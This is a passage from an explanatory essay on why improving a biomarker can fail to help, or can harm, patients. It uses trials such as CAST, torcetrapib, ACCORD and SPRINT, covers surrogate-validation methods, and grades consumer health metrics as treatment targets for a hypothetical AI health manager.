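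In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways this paradox can arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) presents them as questions to ask about any surrogate. Could the treatment harm patients in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate? Could a third factor explain why the surrogate and the outcome move together? Could the people whose surrogate changes with treatment be different from the people whose outcome depends on it? Answering "probably not" to all three justifies more confidence in the surrogate, but a "yes" doesn't prove that it will mislead.

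Reversals may also be rare. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports on a workshop about industry experiments, in which people often have to judge a long-run effect from a short-run one. Most participants did not consider reversals a common concern, and they thought published work overstates them because reversals make interesting reading. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies' experiments seldom involve anything like a drug's toxicity.

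### A harmful direct effect

A direct effect is an effect of a treatment on the outcome that does not pass through the biomarker. For the heart rhythm drugs in CAST, the two causal chains would be:

- drug → fewer extra heartbeats → fewer deaths
- drug → some other change in the heart → more deaths

In the *Preliminary report*, about 30 of every 1,000 patients on placebo died, compared with 77 of every 1,000 on encainide or flecainide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the extra beats prevented 6 of those 30 deaths and that the drugs' direct effect caused 53 more. Then 30 − 6 + 53 = 77 patients would die. In this example, the doctors were right that extra beats kill people, but the drugs still more than doubled the death rate.

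The trial could measure only the net effect, 47 extra deaths per 1,000. The direct effect caused 47 deaths if removing the beats saved nobody, and 77 if removing them would have saved all 30. Suppose a treatment improves a biomarker by *a* units, each unit prevents *b* deaths, and the direct effect causes *c* deaths. The net change in deaths is then *c* − *ab*. A wristband or a blood test can measure *a* very precisely but gives no information about *c*.

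There is good evidence that the drugs in CAST did direct harm. Deaths from a disturbed heart rhythm and cardiac arrests that patients survived totaled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo, so the drugs removed a mild rhythm disturbance but made the lethal kind more common. In *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues compared patients whose heart attacks had produced a Q wave, an abnormal feature on the heart's electrical trace, with patients whose heart attacks had not. The drugs suppressed extra beats about equally well in both groups, yet they multiplied the rate of death or cardiac arrest by 8.7 in patients without the Q wave and by 1.7 in patients with it. If suppressing the beats had caused the harm, the increase should have been similar in both groups.

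The 8.7 figure is imprecise, because only 1.0% of the placebo patients without a Q wave died or had a cardiac arrest, which is probably about two people. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* takes the difference as a sign that the danger came from the drugs acting on heart muscle that was short of blood, rather than from old scars. This is still a hypothesis, but it would fit the finding that repeat heart attacks were about as common on placebo as on the drugs. The drugs may have made a blocked artery deadlier without making blockages more frequent.

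Researchers have found that torcetrapib, the drug that raised HDL cholesterol, also acts outside its intended pathway. It raises blood pressure in rats, according to *High-Density Lipoprotein*, even though rats do not make CETP, the drug's target. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* links the changes in blood pressure and blood salts to mineralocorticoids, the group of hormones that includes aldosterone, and says that blocking CETP does not cause these changes. This evidence establishes that the drug affects the body directly, but not that this effect caused the deaths.

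*High-Density Lipoprotein* questions whether such side effects explain the trial's failure. They would have had to cancel the expected benefit of lower LDL and the even larger expected benefit of higher HDL, and also cause the extra deaths. This objection is strong if raising HDL protects people. But *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* notes that dalcetrapib, which also blocks CETP, raised HDL without torcetrapib's side effects and, like evacetrapib, did not improve outcomes. If higher HDL does nothing, the side effects had much less benefit to cancel, and a direct effect of torcetrapib remains the best explanation of the extra deaths.

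In septic shock, the same action of the drug 546C88 probably both raised blood pressure and harmed patients. Mean blood pressure is roughly the heart's blood output multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. 546C88 stops the vessels from relaxing, which raises resistance. Suppose resistance rises by 50% and the heart, pumping against it, delivers 25% less blood. Pressure changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.75, or about 1.13, so the monitor shows a 13% improvement while the organs receive 25% less blood. These percentages are invented, but both trials of the drug found reduced heart output.

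The size of a direct effect usually depends on the dose. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that a surrogate can still be informative if a drug carries a risk of lethal toxicity unrelated to the surrogate. But if the toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit, a further improvement in the surrogate may bring no gain in survival. Software that raises a dose until a reading reaches its target increases both the benefit and the toxicity but measures only the reading.

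### A common cause

A biomarker can predict death without causing it when an illness causes both. Statisticians call the illness a confounder. In that case, treatment changes the biomarker but not the illness.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 kidney patients. Half are robust and have high haemoglobin, and 10% of them die over the next few years. The other half are frail and have low haemoglobin, and 30% of them die. In the clinic's records, patients with low haemoglobin therefore die three times as often. Suppose a doctor had instead given the frail patients a drug that raised their haemoglobin to the level of the robust ones. The drug does nothing for their frailty, and it causes 3 extra deaths per 100 patients. Every haemoglobin reading in the clinic is now good, but 165 of the 500 frail patients die instead of 150.

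If a common cause is the only link between a biomarker and a patient's health, changing the biomarker neither helps nor harms the patient. Even a small direct harm from the treatment then leaves the patient worse off, because there is no benefit to offset it. Confounding can also hide the fact that raising a biomarker is harmful, if healthier people happen to have more of it. Neither case meets Chen and colleagues' strict definition, which requires that improving the surrogate helps the patient.

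CAST probably involved some confounding as well as a direct effect, since patients who had responded to a drug also did well on placebo. If response was mainly a sign of a healthier heart, the number of deaths prevented in the worked example might be closer to zero than to 6. Confounding is also likely for HDL, given the results for dalcetrapib and evacetrapib.

In a well-documented example from cancer research, patients did not get worse, but improving the number did not reliably help them. Some women with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon finds no remaining tumour. Buyse and colleagues report that women with no remaining tumour later had recurrences or died at 0.44 times the rate of the others. But treatments that made this response more common did not predictably lower the rate of recurrence or death. Women with less dangerous tumours may be more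 likely both to respond and to survive.

### A treatment that changes the wrong people's biomarker

A biomarker's average can improve because of patients for whom it hardly matters, while other patients get worse. In an invented example, a new blood pressure drug affects survival only through blood pressure. It lowers pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) in type A patients, whose survival over the next few years doesn't depend on their blood pressure. It raises pressure by 10 mmHg in type B patients, who are less common and whose survival does depend on it.

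| Patient type | Number of patients | Change in pressure on the drug | Deaths without the drug | Deaths on the drug | Deaths if everyone's pressure fell by 10 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | −10 mmHg | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 200 | +10 mmHg | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | −6 mmHg on average | 46 | 56 | 36 |

The drug lowers average pressure by 6 mmHg, and lowering everyone's pressure by 10 would prevent 10 deaths. So the drug lowers pressure on average, and lower pressure prevents deaths on average, yet the drug still kills 10 people. This can happen because the two effects occur in different patients. The example meets the strict definition of the paradox without any confounding.

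If the drug merely failed to lower pressure in type B patients, nobody would be worse off. A reversal can happen without a direct effect only if the treatment pushes the biomarker the wrong way in some patients, or if the "better" reading is bad for some of them. None of the six historical cases offers good evidence that a reversal happened this way.

The average effect of a treatment may be the wrong measure for one person's health. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Warfarin substantially reduces strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, but it also causes major bleeding, which kills some of them. The paper also gives a mathematical example in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never harms anyone, and the treatment raises the share of good outcomes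 by 3 percentage points. Even so, the treatment leaves 23.5% of patients worse off through effects that bypass the surrogate. The average still improves because 26.5% are better off.

A randomised trial would show the 3 points but couldn't show the 23.5%, because no patient takes both the drug and the placebo at the same time. So a drug could pass its outcome trial and still be bad for Marta.

Ma and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of harm when the biomarker has only two values (good or bad) and the treatment affects patients only through that biomarker. The share of patients whom the treatment harms cannot exceed the share whose biomarker it worsens plus the share for whom a good value is harmful. This guarantee fails with three or more values. One patient might be harmed by a move from low to medium and another by a move from medium to high, and a treatment could cause exactly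 those moves. The guarantee therefore does not cover LDL cholesterol or blood glucose, which have hundreds of possible values.

### Biomarkers that can be too low or too high

VanderWeele's routes concern a treatment that someone gives and then evaluates. An AI health manager keeps adjusting treatment, so the shape of the relation between biomarker and outcome matters more. For many biomarkers it is U-shaped, with harm at both ends. High blood glucose damages blood vessels over years, while very low glucose can cause unconsciousness within hours. Treatment that lowers high glucose reduces harm until the reading reaches the bottom of the U, and lowering it further increases harm.

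The harm from very low glucose is easy to miss in patient records. Nearly all untreated people with type 2 diabetes have glucose above the ideal level, so among them lower readings are associated with better health, and a straight line fits the data well. Very low readings become common only once treatment begins.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out conditions that would exclude the paradox when researchers measure the surrogate and the outcome repeatedly. One is that the expected outcome never gets worse as any present or past reading moves in a fixed "better" direction, such as down for HbA1c. A U-shaped relation breaks this condition, so a target needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Marta's score has no lower limit and gives full points for any HbA1c of 6% or less.

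A lower limit on the average would not be enough, because swings around the average also harm the patient. Suppose the risk from a glucose reading *x* is proportional to (*x* − 110)², which is lowest at 110 mg/dL and rises on both sides. The average risk over many readings is then proportional to (mean − 110)² + SD², where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings vary.

Marta's HbA1c of 7.4% corresponds to a mean glucose of about 165. With an SD of 20, her risk is 55² + 20² = 3,425 units. Her manager then adds drugs that lower the mean to 135 but triple the SD to 60, with frequent lows at night. Her risk is now 25² + 60² = 4,225 units, 23% higher. Her HbA1c, which reflects only the mean, falls to about 6.3% and earns her about 11 more points. The curve is a simplification, since real lows are more immediately dangerous than highs.

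### Correcting the body's response to illness

Sometimes an abnormal reading is part of how the body copes. The heart's output per minute is its rate multiplied by the volume of each beat. At 72 beats a minute and 70 millilitres a beat, Marta's heart pumps about 5 litres a minute. If an ulcer starts to bleed, less blood returns to her heart, and each beat might deliver only 50 millilitres. Her heart then speeds up to 100 beats a minute, which keeps the flow at 5 litres.

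Her health score falls by 12 points because a resting heart rate of 90 or more scores no points. A drug that slowed her heart back to 72 would restore all 12 points but cut her blood flow to 3.6 litres a minute.

Bleeding is a common cause of a fast heart rate and death here, but the fast heart rate also affects survival. Bleeding reduces the amount of blood pumped per beat, which makes death more likely, and it speeds up the heart, which makes death less likely. In hospital records, bleeding patients with fast hearts would die more often than people with normal heart rates, which would make slowing the heart look helpful when it is the wrong treatment. A fast heart rate is still a good warning sign, and software would be right to use it as a reason to call a doctor.

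Of the six cases, septic shock comes closest to this route. Some of the nitric oxide that 546C88 prevented the body from making may have been useful. But there is much stronger evidence that the drug reduced the heart's output, so a direct effect is the safer explanation.

### Cases that nobody has fully explained

It is unclear whether the harm in ACCORD, the trial of intensive glucose lowering, came from low blood glucose, which would suggest a U-shaped relation between glucose and risk, or from a direct effect of the drugs.

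Buyse and colleagues use the term "surrogate-directed treatment changes" for cases in which a reading prompts doctors to alter the treatment. They consider such changes arguably the most important reason why a surrogate that predicts survival can fail to predict a treatment's effect on it. In ACCORD, doctors may have added more drugs when a patient's illness resisted treatment and HbA1c stayed high, and those drugs may have done harm. The harm would then have fallen on people whose HbA1c barely improved, while the group's average looked excellent. Nobody has established that this happened, but any controller that adds treatment when a reading does not improve creates the same risk.

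The extra strokes in TREAT might have come from the higher haemoglobin, which would suggest a U-shaped relation between haemoglobin and risk, or directly from darbepoetin. The kidney trials cannot separate these explanations, because patients with the higher target ended up with more haemoglobin, and reaching that target generally takes more of the drug. Either explanation would also fit the UK registry study, which found possible harm only at the highest of its three targets. The earlier link between higher haemoglobin and longer survival may well have been confounded, since sicker patients tend to be more anaemic.

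The mechanism is also unknown for voxelotor, the sickle cell drug. A direct effect is an obvious guess, because the drug raised haemoglobin and the children still had more pain crises.

### Why correlation and causation are not enough

A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a line, and a treatment can move the whole line. Suppose that, without treatment, a patient's risk of death in percent is exactly 20 − 2*x*, where *x* is the biomarker, so the correlation is perfect. A drug raises everyone's *x* by 1, which should lower the risk by 2 points, but the drug also directly raises the risk by 3 points. Among treated patients the risk is exactly 23 − 2*x*, so the correlation is still perfect, but every patient's risk is 1 point higher than it would have been without the drug. Data on how *x* predicts death in only one of the groups could not show this, no matter how much was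 collected.

Proof that a biomarker causes an outcome is much better evidence than a correlation, because it rules out the possibility that the two are linked only by a common cause. But a treatment that improves the biomarker can still harm the patient in some other way. *Obicetrapib*, a review of the CETP-blocking drugs, describes the relationship between LDL cholesterol and cardiovascular events as causal. Yet torcetrapib, one of these drugs, lowered LDL by about a quarter, and more people died with it than without it.

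The genetic evidence for blocking CETP also looked strong. *Unravelling HDL* describes studies in which people born with less active CETP had higher HDL, lower LDL and less cardiovascular disease. Such studies are natural experiments, because people inherit their genes largely by chance and long before any illness could affect their cholesterol. But these people had both cholesterol changes, so the studies could not show which one protected them. They also had not taken torcetrapib, so the studies could show the effects of having less active CETP but not what else the drug would do to blood pressure, salts or hormones.

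A causal claim about LDL describes what happens when LDL falls and everything else that matters stays the same. Treatments rarely change LDL alone. A drug, a diet and a supplement could each lower Marta's LDL by 43 mg/dL and add 14 points to her score, and one of them could still shorten her life through its other effects.

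## Which biomarkers are safe to aim at, and how would anyone know?

A biomarker is a fairly safe target if many trials of different treatments show that larger improvements in it come with larger benefits to patients. Blood pressure and LDL cholesterol have that kind of evidence, but most wristband measurements do not, even when they predict mortality.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, Prentice wanted a trial of a treatment's effect on the surrogate to double as a valid trial of its effect on the outcome. That requires three things:

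- The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In symbols, λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S), where λ is the hazard at time t, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Patients with the same surrogate value have the same risk whether or not they take the drug.
- A treatment effect on the surrogate always comes with an effect on the average risk of the outcome.

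The biomarker would fail the middle condition for the hypothetical drug that changed a patient's risk of death from (20 − 2*x*)% to (23 − 2*x*)%, where *x* is the biomarker. At *x* = 5, untreated patients have a 10% risk and treated patients 13%, so the biomarker doesn't capture the drug's full effect on risk.

The condition is very hard to establish in practice because it requires a difference of exactly zero. Suppose a trial compares 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated patients with equal readings, and 12% of the treated patients and 10% of the untreated patients die. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. Because that interval includes zero, the surrogate would pass, although the drug may be killing 20 in every 1,000 patients through an effect the biomarker doesn't reflect.

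Comparing patients with equal readings also undoes the randomisation. A treated patient with an LDL of 100 mg/dL might have had 150 without the drug, while an untreated patient with the same reading had 100 all along. The two patients probably differ in their genes, diet and past exposure to cholesterol. Buyse and colleagues note that statisticians can estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate, but only by making untestable assumptions. They conclude that Prentice's criteria remain important as concepts but "have not led to convincing claims of surrogacy". Testing the criteria also requires outcome data from a trial, and if a biomarker meets them for one drug, that is little evidence that it will meet them for the next.

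### Association within patients and across trials

Researchers now usually check two associations separately. The individual-level association is how well the surrogate predicts the outcome among patients, and researchers can measure it from ordinary medical records. The trial-level association is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. To measure it, researchers plot many randomised trials, each as one point, with the effect on the surrogate along one axis and the effect on the outcome along the other. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that a straight line through the points accounts for. It is 1 if the line predicts every trial exactly and 0 if it accounts for none of the variation.

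Suppose researchers run six trials of drugs that improve biomarker A and six of drugs that improve biomarker B, with 5,000 patients in each trial. In all twelve trials, patients with good readings die at half the rate of patients with bad ones.

| Improvement in the biomarker (units) | Deaths prevented per 1,000 by drugs for A | Deaths prevented per 1,000 by drugs for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
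| 2 | 11 | −6 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 21 | 4 |
| 5 | 24 | −9 |
| 6 | 31 | 13 |

A and B are equally good at identifying which patients will die, but the trial-level R² is 0.99 for A and 0.04 for B. If a new drug improved A by 4.5 units, the line would predict about 23 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The same improvement in B would predict almost nothing about deaths, and two of the six drugs for B increased them.

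For each biomarker, the individual-level association is based on 30,000 patients, but the trial-level association is based on only six data points. A company that signs up ten times as many users can measure the individual-level association far more precisely. To learn more about the trial-level association, it would also have to run more randomised comparisons and wait for the outcomes.

Breast cancer is a real example of B. Women with no tumour left after drug treatment did much better than other women, but Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.03 (confidence interval 0 to 0.25) across 12 trials with 11,955 patients. By contrast, in eight trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, which has too much of a growth protein, effects on survival without recurrence predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85.

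Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care sets its cut-offs for surrogates using the correlation R rather than its square. It accepts a surrogate if the whole confidence interval for R is at or above 0.85, and rejects it if the whole interval is at or below 0.7. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, call these cut-offs arbitrary but useful. Weir and Taylor describe an alternative called the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would let researchers predict a benefit with confidence.

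Hip bone density is a recent success. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, analysed placebo-controlled trials of osteoporosis drugs and found a trial-level R² of 0.73 for spinal fractures and 0.71 for all fractures that came to a doctor's attention. The threshold for spinal fractures was a two-year gain in density 1.4 percentage points larger than on placebo. The relationship between density and fractures was roughly the same for the few drugs that build bone as for the many that slow its loss, which is a good reason to trust it for new drugs.

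In December 2025, the FDA accepted hip bone density as a validated surrogate endpoint for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of a fracture (FDA, 2025). The project behind the decision had collected 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, according to the University of California, San Francisco. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* reports that this took 12 years and that no other surrogate endpoint has completed the agency's qualification programme. Even so, the confidence interval around the R² of 0.73 runs from 0.33 to 0.84, or from 0.57 to 0.92 for R itself, so this evidence would be classed as unclear under the German cut-offs.

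### What genes can show about LDL and HDL

Few biomarkers have been tested in as many as 52 trials. Mendelian randomisation is a cheaper test that uses genetic data. Researchers find a gene variant that shifts a biomarker and check whether people who inherited it get the disease more or less often. Dividing the variant's effect on the disease by its effect on the biomarker gives an estimate of how a one-unit change in the biomarker affects the disease. The estimate is sound if the variant changes the biomarker, if nothing else makes carriers unusually healthy or ill, and if the variant affects the disease only through the biomarker.

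Genetic evidence supports LDL as a target. PCSK9 is a protein that reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL from the blood. In a long-running US study, white participants with a less active version of the PCSK9 gene had 15% lower LDL and 47% less coronary heart disease over 15 years than those without it.

HDL cholesterol looks like a poor target. One variant of the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL, raises HDL cholesterol by about 5 mg/dL and barely changes other blood fats. If the ordinary correlation between HDL and heart disease were causal, carriers would have 13% fewer heart attacks. But in a 2012 comparison of about 21,000 people who had had a heart attack with 95,000 who had not, carriers' odds were 0.99 times those of everyone else (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11). So most of the correlation probably comes from other differences between people with high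 and low HDL. Drug trials support this conclusion. Niacin raises HDL, as the CETP-blocking drugs do, but *Assessment of the Role of Niacin in Managing Cardiovascular Disease Outcomes* finds no evidence that adding it to a statin (the standard type of LDL-lowering drug) helps patients.

Good genetic evidence for a biomarker doesn't guarantee that changing it with a drug will improve health. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle similar to LDL, and a person's level depends mostly on genes. People who inherit high levels have more heart disease, which made Lp(a) one of the most promising targets in cardiology. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78% in a trial with more than 8,300 adults but made no clear difference to cardiovascular outcomes. All the participants already had cardiovascular disease and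 an Lp(a) of at least 70 mg/dL, according to HCPLive's *Pelacarsen Misses Primary Endpoint in Lp(a)HORIZON Phase 3 Trial* (2026).

European Biotechnology's *Novartis’ Lp(a) drug misses Phase 3 endpoint* leaves open whether Lp(a) is the wrong target or needs to fall further. Timing may also matter, because people with a helpful gene variant have lower Lp(a) from birth, whereas these patients began treatment after decades of exposure. Genetic evidence is therefore a good reason to run an outcome trial but can't replace it.

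### Two successes: LDL cholesterol and blood pressure

Statins have the best record of any treatment that lowers LDL. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. Each 39 mg/dL drop in LDL reduced heart attacks, strokes and other major vascular events by about 22% and deaths from any cause by about 10%.

If a statin lowered Marta's LDL by 40%, from 172 to 103 mg/dL, her risk of a major event would fall by about 36%. Her ten-year risk is 9%, so this would mean roughly 3 fewer events over ten years for every 100 people like her. Her health score would also rise by 23 points, and here the points would correspond to a real benefit.

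Unlike statins, evolocumab lowers LDL by blocking PCSK9, which imitates the effect of the helpful gene variant. The American College of Cardiology's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025) reports on a trial in people who had never had a heart attack or stroke. After 48 weeks, median LDL was 45 mg/dL on evolocumab and 109 on placebo, and cardiovascular outcomes improved. The College's *New Research Shows Benefits of Evolocumab, Laroprovstat* (2026) reports that major coronary events fell by 41% in participants with higher Lp(a) and by 35% in those with lower Lp(a). Evidence from genes, statins and an unrelated drug therefore supports LDL as a target, which is about as strong as evidence for a biomarker gets.

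The evidence on blood pressure is just as strong. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites a meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants. The further a treatment lowered systolic pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and deaths.

The SPRINT trial randomly assigned 9,361 people at high cardiovascular risk to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 or below 140 millimetres of mercury. Like ACCORD, it tested a target and let doctors choose the drugs. After a median of 3.3 years, 155 people in the lower-target group and 210 in the other had died, a hazard ratio of 0.73 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.90). The lower target prevented about one death for every 85 people assigned to it, but it also caused more fainting and sudden kidney injury. The researchers stopped SPRINT early because of the benefit, so the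 trial may exaggerate that benefit, as the trials stopped early for harm may exaggerate the harm.

SPRINT excluded people with diabetes, so its result did not automatically apply to Marta. An earlier comparison of the same two targets in 4,733 people with diabetes, also part of ACCORD, found no clear reduction in cardiovascular events overall. In 2024, BPROAD, a Chinese trial of 12,821 people with diabetes, reported a 21% reduction. A health manager could now defend the lower target for her, but it would have had to guess when SPRINT's results came out in 2015.

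### What the US regulator accepts

FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains that the agency accepts a validated surrogate as evidence of benefit, but that a "reasonably likely" one can support only accelerated approval. FDA approved voxelotor through this second route.

FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* ties each biomarker to a disease, a group of patients, a type of approval and the way the drug works. For ordinary high blood pressure, the agency accepts blood pressure whatever the drug's mechanism. For distributive shock, which includes septic shock, the entry covers only two groups of pressure-raising drugs, and the drug 546C88 belongs to neither. HbA1c is listed for glucose-lowering drugs in diabetes, and LDL for lipid-lowering drugs in people with high cholesterol. The agency decides each case separately and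 warns companies not to assume that a surrogate that suits one programme will suit another.

A biomarker's inclusion in the table is weaker evidence that it is a safe target than it seems. The table includes haemoglobin response for sickle cell drugs with voxelotor's mechanism, even though Pfizer withdrew voxelotor in 2024. Joshua Wallach, an epidemiologist at Emory University, and colleagues searched for meta-analyses supporting 37 of the listed surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer and found none for 22 of them (59%), according to FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says* (2024). Some of the 22 may still be good surrogates, since a rare disease may never have enough trials for a meta-analysis. But a health manager that treated every listed biomarker as a safe target would often be doing so without support from a meta-analysis.

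### Why a new treatment does not inherit the evidence

Ellenberg warned in 1993 that a surrogate suited to one class of treatments may not suit another class that works differently. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* accordingly requires anyone who proposes a surrogate to specify the clinical outcome, the class of treatment and the population.

Several drugs have improved an accepted biomarker without the expected benefit. *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease* gives three examples. Rosiglitazone lowers HbA1c but raises the risk of heart attack, and sibutramine lowers body weight but raises the risk of heart attack and stroke. Aliskiren lowered blood pressure in the ALTITUDE trial, but patients taking it had more strokes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence against rosiglitazone is strongest for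 heart failure. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* describes a six-year trial of 4,447 patients in which rosiglitazone increased hospital admissions for heart failure and did not improve cardiovascular risk.

The same drug can also help one group of patients and not another. Ivabradine slows the heart and does little else. In SHIFT, a trial in patients with chronic heart failure, it reduced cardiovascular deaths and heart failure admissions by 18%. SIGNIFY tested it in 19,102 patients who had coronary artery disease but no heart failure. It slowed their hearts by about 10 beats a minute, but 6.8% of those taking it died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack, compared with 6.4% on placebo. That drop in heart rate would add almost 7 points to Marta's score whether or not she had heart failure. She doesn't, so SIGNIFY is the more relevant trial, and it suggests that she would not benefit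 from the change that earned those points.

A surrogate can lose its value as medicine changes. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before a tumour grows once predicted its effect on survival with a trial-level R² of 0.98. In a later and larger set of trials, the R² was 0.46. Patients whose tumours grew now had more treatments available, so a delay in growth was a weaker predictor of how long they would live.

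Combinations of treatments are the hardest case for an AI health manager. Ten treatments, each with good evidence, can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and outcome trials have tested very few of them. ALTITUDE tested one combination, aliskiren added to a related blood pressure drug. In ACCORD, doctors used approved drugs, but they used more of them and changed them more often than usual. Most combinations are probably harmless, and doctors already prescribe many untested ones, but trials of the individual treatments cannot show which combinations are harmful.

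### How often later trials confirm a surrogate result

To learn how often surrogates fail, researchers have to follow up a complete set of surrogate trials, not just the famous failures. Between 1990 and 2011, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and *JAMA* published 220 cardiovascular trials with a surrogate as the main endpoint. The treatment improved the surrogate in 157 of them (71%). Researchers later ran an outcome trial for only 59 of the 220.

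| Result on the surrogate | Later outcome trials | Outcome trials that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 44 | 24 (55%) |
| Did not improve | 15 | 3 (20%) |

A good surrogate result was followed by a real benefit about half the time, while a bad one was usually followed by no benefit. A biomarker is therefore more useful to an AI health manager for dropping a treatment than for justifying one. Researchers probably chose the most promising treatments for outcome trials, so the true rate of confirmation may be lower than 55%. The 20 treatments that failed also include some that simply had no effect, so the 45% failure rate overstates how often an improved biomarker was followed by harm.

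The record in cancer is worse. Kemp and Prasad describe a review of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival, which found a strong correlation in only 15 (23%). They also cite a follow-up of 36 cancer drugs that US regulators had approved on surrogates between 2008 and 2012. After a median of 4.4 years, 5 had extended survival in a randomised trial, 18 had failed to, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was unknown. Even excluding those 13, only 5 of the 23 drugs had extended survival.

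*Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with a surrogate as the main outcome overestimate treatment benefits by more than 40%. Software that ranked treatments by their effect on biomarkers would have the same bias and would favour the treatments with the least evidence on health outcomes.

### What consumer devices and tests track

The regulator's table for adults includes none of the scores that consumer products promote most heavily, such as biological age, heart-rate variability and sleep quality, partly because no drug company has needed them for an approval. A better test than inclusion in the table is whether changing a score helps people, but most of these scores lack the trials needed to show this.

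**Biological age.** An epigenetic clock estimates a person's "biological age" from DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that change over a lifetime. *Aging Is Bad for You?* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2025), by Michael Hauskeller and Liam Shore, discusses a healthy 56-year-old whose test gave a biological age of 65. The company that sold the test also recommended its own supplements. Hauskeller and Shore accept that clocks are fairly reliable indicators of the risk of some age-related diseases, which is individual-level evidence. But they call biological age a fiction, because the number depends on the markers, the method of calculation and even the tissue tested. Many companies also keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders cannot check them.

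Trials support the complaint that the answer depends on the clock. In CALERIE, 220 adults either cut their calories for two years or ate as usual. Eating less slowed the DunedinPACE clock by 2 to 3% but did not clearly change two others, PhenoAge and GrimAge. A manager could therefore report success or failure depending on which clock it used. In 2025, researchers on the Swiss part of the DO-HEALTH trial reported that a daily omega-3 supplement slowed several clocks by about three or four months over three years. Yet in the full trial of 2,157 older adults, omega-3 had not clearly improved any of the main clinical outcomes, which included fractures, infections and memory. DO-HEALTH was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths, so this doesn't prove the clocks wrong, but nobody knows whether people who get a younger reading will live longer as a result.

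**Heart-rate variability** is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and low values often accompany illness and stress. A common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. Intervals of 800, 820 and 790 milliseconds give about 25 milliseconds. In atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke, the intervals might be 600, 1,000 and 700, which give about 354. Software that aimed only to raise this number would count the disorder as a great improvement. Good devices try to exclude irregular beats, but the example shows that a higher value is not always better.

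VO2 max is the most oxygen a person can use during hard exercise, usually given in millilitres per minute for each kilogram of body weight. It predicts survival well, and exercise that raises it has many other benefits, so it is a sensible guide for someone planning their training. But a watch estimates VO2 max without measuring oxygen, largely from how fast the heart beats at a given running or walking speed. A beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, could therefore raise the estimate without improving fitness. Weight loss can also raise the figure, even if some of the lost weight is muscle. If a person drops from 70 to 63 kilograms and still uses 2,100 millilitres a minute, the figure rises from 30 to about 33.

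**Sleep scores.** A wristband infers sleep mainly from movement and heart rate, then combines duration, interruptions and estimated sleep stages into a score using the manufacturer's own weights. A sedative that kept someone still could improve the score and leave them groggy the next day. Marta's manager can get a better measure by asking her each morning whether she feels rested and stays alert, which are clinical outcomes in their own right.

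The evidence for lowering HbA1c comes from people with diabetes. Glucose normally rises after a meal, and outcome trials have not shown that healthy people live longer if they flatten those rises. The easiest way to flatten them is to eat less carbohydrate, but someone who replaced it with butter could raise their LDL, which is a well-established risk.

### Biomarkers graded as targets

In the table below, "good" means trials of several kinds of treatment link a larger change in the biomarker to fewer bad outcomes. "Fair" means changing it helps within limits. "Unproven" means it predicts outcomes, or plausibly could, but trials have not shown that changing it helps. "Poor" means treatments changed it substantially and the expected benefit did not appear. Even a "good" grade applies only to tested treatments used within sensible limits. Of the 100 points in Marta's score, 40 are for a good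 target, 40 for a fair one and 20 for a poor one.

| Biomarker | Main evidence | Grade as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 123 trials, and SPRINT for a target below 120 in people without diabetes | Good, with a lower limit |
| LDL cholesterol | Genes, statins and evolocumab agree, but torcetrapib lowered LDL and increased deaths | Good, with drugs that have outcome trials |
| Hip bone density | Trial-level R² of about 0.7 across several types of drug | Good, for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis |
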